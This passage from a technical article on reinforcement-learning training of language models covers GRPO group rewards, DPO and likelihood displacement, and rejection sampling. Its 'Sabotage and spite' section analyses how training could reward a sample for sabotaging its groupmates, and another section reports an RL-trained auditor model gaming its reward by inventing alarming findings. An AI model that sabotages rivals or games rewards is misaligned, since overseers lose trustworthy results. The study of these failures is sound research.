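The trainer recomputes the rewards after removing the sample, so the second term does not depend on that sample and is a proper baseline. If all four jokes have a quality of 1, their mean reward is 0.83. Removing one of the bug jokes leaves three different jokes with a mean reward of 1, so the removed joke gets −0.67. Removing one of the other jokes lowers the mean to 0.67, so that joke gets +0.67. Ordinary GRPO gives −0.17 and +0.17, which have the right signs but are a quarter of the size.

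The method needs no extra calls to a reward model when rewards are built from pairwise distances, but a judge that scores the whole set would need one more call per sample. With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the trainer uses the other sample and the rest of the batch to estimate the pair's total reward, then subtracts that estimate. In calculations with matched step sizes, the variance with four or more samples is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the leave-one-out method.

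If the bonus is added to quality and depends only on how much two answers differ, multiplying it by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), where G is the group size, makes GRPO's expected update match the full gradient. This factor is 3 with four samples and about 2 with 64. No factor works with two samples. If the distance between answers instead multiplies graded quality scores, no factor works at any group size.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) had already found a correction for one kind of reward, used to train a model to draw samples from a stated distribution. Asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They reward each sample with twice the gap between its outcome's target probability and that outcome's frequency among the other samples. Training this way reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%. A single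 score for the whole group would not work, because every advantage would be zero. Subtracting the group mean still pushes the model slightly toward fewer outcomes, but with 64 samples it moves the ideal policy by at most 1.6 percentage points of probability.

### Testing the predictions on a 9-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on multiple-choice prompts that it answered with a single letter, so they could read its whole policy from the probabilities of four tokens. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each sample's reward was its option's quality plus the share of its groupmates that chose a different option. According to the theory, training should settle where every option still in use has the same credit. With groups of four, an option's credit is its quality plus 2/3 × (1 − its probability). The best two options both reach 1.083 at probabilities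 of 0.875 and 0.125. The third reaches only 0.867 even at zero probability, so it disappears.

| Method | Predicted probabilities | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two samples | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, four samples | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO, four samples | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.532, 0.288, 0.136, 0.045 |

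In all twelve runs with an exact prediction, the differences between predicted and trained probabilities added up to 0.018 or less.

The next test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers that people in many countries gave. The model was told to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with the goal of matching that country's distribution of answers. Each sample's reward was twice the share of people who gave its answer, minus the share of the other samples in its group that gave the same answer. Training lasted 200 steps of 256 samples. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's and the people's shares for each answer, measured on 510 new questions. It was 0.20 before training.

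| Method | Two samples per question | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two samples, GRPO left the model much further from human opinion than it was before training. Two samples that agree receive the same penalty, so the penalty cancels and only the popularity of each answer counts. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's answers were the same. REINFORCE, which ignores a sample's effect on the other samples in the group, reached 0.13.

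For open-ended writing, they used a reward like the one in the two-sample example and tested on NoveltyBench, which measures whether ten samples include different good answers. Its utility score adds up the quality of the new answers, giving later ones less weight.

| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, two samples | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
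| Team-GRPO, two samples | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight samples | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on two samples gave 23 as its answer seven times out of ten. Raising the bonus made its answers more alike, as the theory predicts. But its first answer was better than Team-GRPO's, so a developer who wanted one good answer and cared little about variety might prefer GRPO.

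The damage is less certain in larger groups. Li and colleagues also used eight samples and subtracted the group mean, yet their 8-billion-parameter model gave slightly more distinct answers after training (5.49) than before (5.28). A weakened bonus can evidently still be strong enough, although their model, distance measure and evaluation differed from those of Gao and colleagues. Larger groups don't always help, though. In exact calculations for a reward that multiplies correctness by the number of strategies in the group, GRPO reached 67% of Team-GRPO's average reward with two samples but only 44% with eight, because it settled on a single correct strategy.

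### Sabotage and spite

Training can reinforce harm to the other samples when their reward has a negative weight. Suppose four samples share a resource and would each score 0.9. Any sample can spoil the resource, which lowers its own score by 0.05 and each other sample's score by 0.1. Spoiling therefore changes own(y) by −0.05 and others(y) by −0.3. The credit for spoiling is −0.35 with a weight of +1 and −0.05 with a weight of 0. Under GRPO, where the weight is −1/3, it is −0.05 + 0.3/3 = +0.05.

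If one sample does it, the rewards are 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. The sabotaging sample loses reward but gets an advantage of +0.0375, or +1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation. Updates would keep strengthening the behavior until every sample showed it. All four would then score 0.55 and have zero advantage, and a sample that stopped would score lower than the rest.

Mallen of Redwood Research lists zero-sum reward seeking as a motive that fits this incentive. A model with this motive seeks a reward that is high relative to those of other attempts at the same input. In his example, a GRPO sample finds a way to sabotage the rewards of the other samples in its group, and training would select for this. He adds that with a value network, a model might also benefit from sabotaging attempts at similar inputs, and that zero-sum reward seekers might be less likely to collude.

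The same arithmetic appears in the evolutionary theory of spite, which is behaviour that harms others at a cost to oneself. W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1970 that an animal in a small population is negatively related to all the others when relatedness is measured against the population average (recounted in Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020, *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*). In a population of N, this relatedness is −1/(N − 1), the same weight that GRPO gives to a groupmate's reward in a group of N. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour when its effect on others, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost. For the saboteur, (−1/3) × (−0.3) − 0.05 = +0.05, the same credit as before. Schaffer (1988) showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that evolutionarily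 stable players in finite populations also act to lower their competitors' payoffs, and do so more in smaller populations.

Patel and colleagues object to calling this spite. They consider the behaviour selfish because harming others at random benefits the actor by reducing the competition it faces. In their account, true spite requires harm aimed at less related individuals. In training, sabotage looks spiteful if one counts reward, because the saboteur gives some up and gets none back, but it is selfish if one counts reinforcement, which the saboteur gains.

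A policy that aims for reward would therefore leave the resource alone, while one that aims for reinforcement would spoil it. The second policy would give up as much as 0.1 of its own reward to lower every groupmate's reward by 0.1, whatever the group size. Harming a single groupmate helps it less in a large group, because the gain is only 1/(G − 1) of the damage.

### Does a sample have the means?

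Mallen's sabotage case is hypothetical, and it requires an environment or a scoring rule that links the samples. In most of the dozen methods with group-dependent rewards that Gao and colleagues classify, the scoring links them. One method trains cooperating agents on a team reward, but it takes its baseline from other episodes, so it doesn't create this incentive for sabotage.

Under a diversity bonus, a sample can lower its groupmates' rewards by giving the answer they are likely to give. Suppose a policy with two samples per prompt gives an answer of quality 1 80% of the time and one of quality 0.5 otherwise, and a sample earns a bonus of 1 if its partner's answer differs. The common answer has an expected reward of 1.2 and the rare one 1.3, so a policy aiming for reward picks the rare answer. The bonus cancels out of the advantages, which average +0.05 for the common answer and −0.2 for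 the rare one, so a policy aiming for reinforcement picks the common answer. The updates in Gao and colleagues' experiments also pushed models toward repeating one answer.

With rankings, a sample earns reward by beating the others, so both policies aim for that. If a sample could make the others look worse to the judge, a reward-aiming policy would also have an incentive to do so.

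## Preference pairs, where only the margin over the rejected answer counts

Training from human feedback usually starts with an annotator reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. The data record only which answer won. A trainer can fit a reward model to these pairs and then run PPO or GRPO, or update the policy on the pairs directly. Either way, the pairs contain information only about the difference between two answers, not about how good either one is alone.

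### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that

probability that the annotator prefers A to B = logistic(s_A − s_B)

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because adding a constant to both leaves the difference unchanged.

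The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), fixing one constant determines all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Annotators do not compare answers to different prompts, so no chain connects them. The reward model still outputs a specific score for each answer, but the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

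A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score also isn't the probability that an answer is correct, and that getting that probability would take a separate calibration step. Subtracting the group mean removes the per-prompt constant, while subtracting a batch mean leaves part of it in the update weights, where it averages out but adds noise.

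Sometimes no set of scores fits the preferences. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three score differences must all be positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that uneven attention among annotators generally produces such inconsistencies. Trainers fit the model anyway, and the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that careful annotators would give.

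### How DPO turns a comparison into an update

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the free constant to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal of maximizing the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. The policy that achieves this has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward, however, gives

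r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is the answer's implicit reward, which is positive if the answer is more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

Let m be the margin, the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is −log logistic(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −logistic(−m). By the chain rule, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

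β · logistic(−m) · (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected))

The chosen and rejected answers get equal and opposite update weights. Both weights include the factor logistic(−m), which is the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is better. Both weights therefore move toward zero as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the pair's margin is 0. Updates on other pairs might lower the margin to −2, and later updates might raise it to 4.

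| Margin | Implied probability of the recorded verdict | Loss | Weight of the preferred answer | Weight of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | +0.088 | −0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.0018 | −0.0018 |

Training pushes 49 times as hard on a pair with a margin of −2 as on one with a margin of 4. Every pair starts with the same weight, whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better. If several annotators judge the same pair and 73% choose the first answer, the opposing pushes balance at a margin of 1, which matches the difference in scores. With only one verdict per pair, there is no opposing push, so the margin can keep growing, though more and more slowly.

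Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the shrinking factor could cause the model's output to degenerate. Later methods changed the factor. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the update weights of more than a dozen methods. For one of them, IPO, the weight is proportional to a target margin minus the current margin, so once a pair passes the target, IPO pushes the preferred answer down and the rejected one up.

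### When the preferred answer loses probability

Since DPO's loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. With β at 1 and the starting policy as the reference, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The two answers together lose 0.19 of probability, which moves to answers outside the pair.

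Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect "likelihood displacement" and produced it in a very small setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token indicating agreement or disagreement. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts.

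| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability, before training and at its lowest | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65, 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99, 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer, which does no harm. In the first two rows, training a model to prefer "No" made "Yes" more likely.

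This could not happen in the three-answer policy of the earlier examples, where each answer had its own logit. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector with an internal vector shared by all tokens. To a first approximation, DPO moves the shared vector by the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and one coordinate of the vectors measures denial, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The shared vector then moves by 1 − 2 = −1 in that coordinate, which changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, as intended, but both of their logits fall while the logit for "Yes" rises.

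Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. A refusal was preferred over a compliant answer, and a reward model chose between answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new requests.

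### Causes and remedies

Chen and colleagues give a condition for when the preferred answer falls. Let g be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and h that of the rejected answer's, and let a and b be the sizes of their update weights. For a small step,

change in the preferred answer's log-probability ∝ a · |g|² − b · (g · h)

change in the rejected answer's log-probability ∝ a · (g · h) − b · |h|²

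DPO gives the two gradients equal weight (a = b), so the preferred answer's log-probability falls when g · h exceeds |g|². This happens only if the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. If |g| is 1, |h| is 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then g · h is 1.6. With both weights at 1, the log-probability changes by −0.6 for the preferred answer and −2.4 for the rejected one.

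Chen and colleagues remedy this by rebalancing the weights during training. In this example, any b between 0.4a and 0.625a lowers the probability of the rejected answer without lowering that of the preferred one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also weakens the push on the rejected answer, depending on the pair's current probabilities.

Razin and colleagues changed the data instead. They scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal vectors for its two answers. Among subsets of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, those with higher scores showed larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a cause, did not predict the fall. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more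 than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers directly.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They show that DPO's loss also fits a flawed version of the original goal, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best policies for that version give each of those answers at most 37% of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls.

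Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and with SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's.

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
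|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Displacement may not have made DPO's summaries worse, because training repeatedly on the same pairs can do damage in other ways. The two methods also did about equally well on general chat benchmarks after one pass.

The damage probably depends on how many good answers exist. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found that DPO weakens performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the probability loss to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

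*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* finds that GRPO has the same weakness. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that, in models that use tools, wrong answers make the problem worse when the policy gave them low probability or when they resemble correct ones.

### GRPO with two samples

The resemblance is closest when GRPO draws only two samples. Dividing by the spread then keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as noted earlier. If the rewards differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is

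½ · (∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser))

This has the same direction as DPO's gradient, with a constant in place of β · logistic(−m). The leave-one-out method does not divide by the standard deviation, so by the formula Lambert gives, its advantages are r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₁. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 then give advantages of ±0.1, compared with ±1 in GRPO.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is a form of DPO that generates its own pairs during training. For larger groups, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that if rewards are right-or-wrong and clipping is ignored, GRPO's update is a positively weighted average of such pairwise updates.

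GRPO's weight stays fixed while DPO's shrinks, but useful GRPO pairs become rarer. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, a correct answer gets +1 only if the other sample is wrong, so its average weight is 1 − p. A wrong answer's average weight is −p. Subtracting the true success rate from the reward would give the same weights, so two-sample GRPO optimizes plain accuracy, without the extra emphasis that larger groups put on very easy and very hard prompts.

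Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% with groups of two and 75.9% with groups of sixteen. Small groups still call for caution, because groups of four did far worse than groups of eight in Nie and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues recommend adding prompts to each batch to make up for the noise.

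### Pairwise judging as a reward

A trainer can also ask a judge to compare answers during reinforcement learning. Rosu and Wang (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* to train an auditor, a language model that questions another model to find hidden behaviours. They started from Claude Haiku 4.5 and planted behaviours in the target models' instructions.

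The researchers first scored each investigation separately. One reward measured how concerning the target's behaviour looked, and another gave a yes-or-no score on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which proved more robust. The best auditor learned to run controlled experiments, varying its questions and treating the replies as data, while auditors trained on separate scores turned to manipulation or pressed for confessions.

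Besides using comparisons, the researchers had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. When these targets made up half of each batch, the auditor's audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers do not isolate why comparisons worked better, but a second investigation of the same target may make an invented finding easier to spot.

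Pairwise judging may also be more accurate. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trains a generator of driving scenes, a pairwise model predicted 95% of test preferences and a pointwise model predicted 91%. But comparing every pair among eight samples takes 28 judgments instead of eight. *Think Before You Score* (2026) adds that with fewer comparisons, a sample's reward depends on which samples it is compared with. It therefore trains a reward model on pairs, but trains the policy on the scores this model gives to individual samples.

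### What a policy gains by winning

If the reward is the judge's verdict, a reward-aiming policy and a reinforcement-aiming policy both try to win. They can differ when the reward is a graded score and training keeps only the order, as two-sample GRPO does. If the other sample scores 0.5, answers that score 0.6 and 0.9 both get a weight of +1, so a reinforcement-aiming policy has no reason to improve an answer that is already sure to win. It also has a reason to avoid gambles that would raise its average score but win less often, as in the small groups discussed earlier.

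Pairing an answer with a weaker one helps only a policy that aims for reinforcement. An answer that scores 0.6 gets a reinforcement of +1 if the other answer scores 0.5 and −1 if it scores 0.7, while its reward stays at 0.6. The policy normally cannot choose the other answer, because the software draws both samples from the same policy.

When the policy generates the pairs for DPO, the weight of a win also depends on how training has already changed the probabilities of the two answers. A win at a margin of −2 counts 49 times as much as one at 4, whatever the quality of the answers. Because of likelihood displacement, an answer with a positive weight may still become less likely. If training is to make the winning answer more likely, that answer should have little in common with the losing one.

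### Pairs that other models wrote

Much DPO training is offline, on a fixed set of pairs that other models generated. The policy then produces no samples during training, so its aims cannot affect the data. The updates can still change its behavior, and the quality of the preferred answer matters surprisingly little.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference instead lowered it to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, to 6.1.

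The effect was much smaller for general ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate preferred answers from weaker models lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it to 64.5. A larger test paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from much stronger models. The preferred answers worked as long as they were not much worse than the trained model's own. Above that level, the size of the gap between the paired answers mattered most.

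## Rejection sampling and best-of-n as selection by threshold or rank

Instead of using advantages, a trainer can discard the poor answers and fine-tune the model to imitate the rest. Rejection sampling keeps every answer that reaches a threshold, such as a pass from a checker. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers to the same prompt. Researchers often call both methods rejection sampling. The discarded answers never get a negative weight, unlike the rejected answer in a DPO pair.

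### From STaR to current training pipelines

STaR (2022) had a model write one solution to each problem, kept the solutions that reached the right answer and retrained the original model on them. For difficult problems, STaR put the answer in the prompt and asked only for the reasoning. RAFT (2023) sampled several answers per prompt, kept the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the current model on them and repeated the cycle. ReST (2023) and its successor ReST-EM also alternated between sampling and training. Meta also filtered answers with a reward model for the Llama 2 chat models. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning.

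Developers now often combine these filters with reinforcement learning, or use them to copy a stronger model. *Marathoner* (2026) has the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, then fine-tunes a 9-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 successful runs. *MintAct* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for phones, desktop computers, websites and visual tools, then fine-tunes a single model on their successful runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also merges specialists, but it has the final model write its own answers and trains that model to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes the solutions, and a fresh copy trained on the best of them enters the second.

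### The filters as update weights

A threshold turns every reward into one of two weights:

update weight = 1 if reward ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

With a threshold of 0.6, an answer that scores 0.6 gets the same weight as a perfect answer that scores 1, while an answer that scores 0.59 gets none.

Let p be the policy's chance of passing. On freshly drawn answers, the expected update is ∇p, as in REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward. A baseline would give failures a negative weight without changing the average effect of a single small step. The lack of negative weights still matters because of sampling noise and because trainers often reuse the same answers many times.

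If k of n answers pass and the trainer averages over only those k, each has an effective weight of n/k. In a group of eight, a single passing answer gets a weight of 8, while four passing answers get 2 each. Davis and Recht show that this approximately maximizes the average logarithm of p, and that sampling until a fixed number of answers pass does so exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately pursues the same objective with its MaxRL weighting. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt also raises the share of hard prompts in the data. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer weather questions, keeps at most two fully correct runs per question. It prefers runs with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter answers, so it uses both a threshold and a ranking.

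Under best-of-n, an answer's weight depends on its rank. Let F be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins if all n − 1 competitors score lower, which has probability F^(n−1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution of the winners, including ties. With continuous scores, it is

probability among winners = n · F^(n−1) · original probability

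The table shows the result for groups of eight.

| Share of answers that score lower | Chance of winning | Probability among winners, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| 70% | 8.2% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 47.8% | 3.8 |
| 99% | 93.2% | 7.5 |

If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, only about the top quarter of its answers become more likely. An answer that beats 70% of the others loses a third of its probability, even though no answer has a negative weight.

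Lambert also describes choosing the top answers from all prompts together. In his example, five prompts have four answers each, and the best scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the best answer per prompt keeps all five. Choosing the top five overall replaces the answer that scored 0.6 with a second answer from the third prompt that scored 0.7, so it works like a threshold of 0.7. A reward model trained on comparisons leaves the level of scores on each prompt arbitrary, so a common threshold can favour prompts whose scores just happen to be higher.

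### How filtering compares with full reinforcement learning

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with other methods on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. Their improved version, RAFT++, corrects for answers generated by a slightly older policy and limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

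| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO while training only on correct answers. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

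*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a much larger gap, from training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on at most 100 counting problems, each with a single whole number as its answer. For rejection sampling, the starting model generated one batch of 192 answers to each problem and was then trained on all the correct ones. GRPO drew new answers at every step. Before training, the model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

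| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Mixed, only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it on each set of problems and only one of GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed set. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap. On the problems the model sometimes solved, three rounds of rejection sampling, each using new answers from the latest model, reached 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap.

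The two studies are compatible, since Xiong and colleagues drew new answers at every iteration and used thousands of times more problems. Filtering seems to come close to GRPO when samples are fresh and plentiful. Chaudhry's results show that filtering a single batch from the starting model can fall well short, at least on this one type of problem.

### Training without negative examples

Xiong and colleagues trace the late slowdown of RAFT++ to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. A policy that keeps writing similar solutions has fewer chances to find better ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that training only on correct answers quickly lowers entropy and shortens answers. It also finds that training only on wrong answers keeps entropy higher and lengthens answers, and concludes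 that training needs both kinds.

Chance alone can reduce variety when every kept answer gets a positive weight. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and both methods always work. The chance that two random answers use different methods is then 50%. If the trainer keeps four answers and the model copies their proportions exactly, that chance falls to 37.5% on average, because two draws from the new policy copy the same kept answer a quarter of the time. Each further round multiplies the average by three quarters, until only one method is left. Real fine-tuning copies less exactly, so the loss would be slower. Under GRPO, the reward causes no such drift, because a group in which all four answers pass has no effect.

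Negative examples can also ruin a policy, because repeatedly training against old failures can lower their log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing negative examples gives the objective an upper bound and makes training stable.

Discarding a failed attempt also wastes its good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Training only on successful runs improved the share of tasks solved by 2.4%. The gain was 3.7% when they also kept the failed runs but didn't train on the steps that a critic model judged wrong. Those steps stayed in the context, so the agent could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

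### A safe answer against a risky one

Suppose a policy chooses between a safe answer that always scores 0.7 and a risky one that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.3. The trainer keeps the best of eight answers and breaks ties at random. A risky answer grouped with seven safe ones is kept whenever it scores 1, which is 30% of the time, while each answer in a group of eight safe ones is kept only 12.5% of the time.

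Let q be the share of risky answers among the policy's samples. The winner is risky if at least one risky answer scores 1, or if all eight answers are risky and all score 0. If the model learns to match the winners' proportions exactly, the risky share in the next round is

1 − (1 − 0.3q)^8 + (0.7q)^8

Starting from a share of 1%, the policy changes as follows.

| Round | Risky share | Average reward |
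|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 72% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.31 |

Training on the winners takes the policy almost entirely to the risky answer, and its average reward falls by more than half.

Ordinary policy gradient training and GRPO both suppress the risky answer. If the policy makes a single softmax choice, the expected gradient on the risky answer's logit is q(1 − q)(0.3 − 0.7), which is negative whenever the policy mixes risky and safe answers. Under GRPO, a risky answer grouped with seven safe ones gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, which averages −1.06. Best-of-n discards the failures, so they cannot offset the successes.

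The effect depends on the group size, n. When risky answers are rare, each round multiplies their share by about 0.3n, so they die out in groups of two or three. In groups of four, they settle at about 45% of the samples.

A threshold favours risky answers only when it is higher than the safe answer's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the safe answer always passes and the risky one passes 30% of the time, so the share of risky answers shrinks. With a threshold of 0.8, only successful risky answers pass, so the model trains only on those.

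Biologists and philosophers of science have described similar effects. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that pass on their habits when they succeed. Risk-taking spreads more often as selection becomes stronger, because the few most successful laboratories tend to be risk-takers. *Patterns of environmental variance across environments and traits in domestic cattle* notes that strong selection for a high trait value can favour more variable individuals, since they produce more extreme values.

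The example assumes that a risky answer's text has no effect on whether it succeeds. If success depended on the method used, the model would learn the successful methods by imitation, and its risky answers would succeed more often in later rounds. The calculation therefore applies best when the score depends on a noisy judge or an unpredictable environment.

### Distilling best-of-n into a policy

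The risky policy would make sense if the finished system also drew eight answers and used the best one. The best of eight risky answers scores 0.94 on average, compared with 0.70 for eight safe ones. The ideal mixture is about 84% risky and averages 0.96, because the system can use a safe answer when every risky one fails. Training on winners pushes the share of risky answers above that level.

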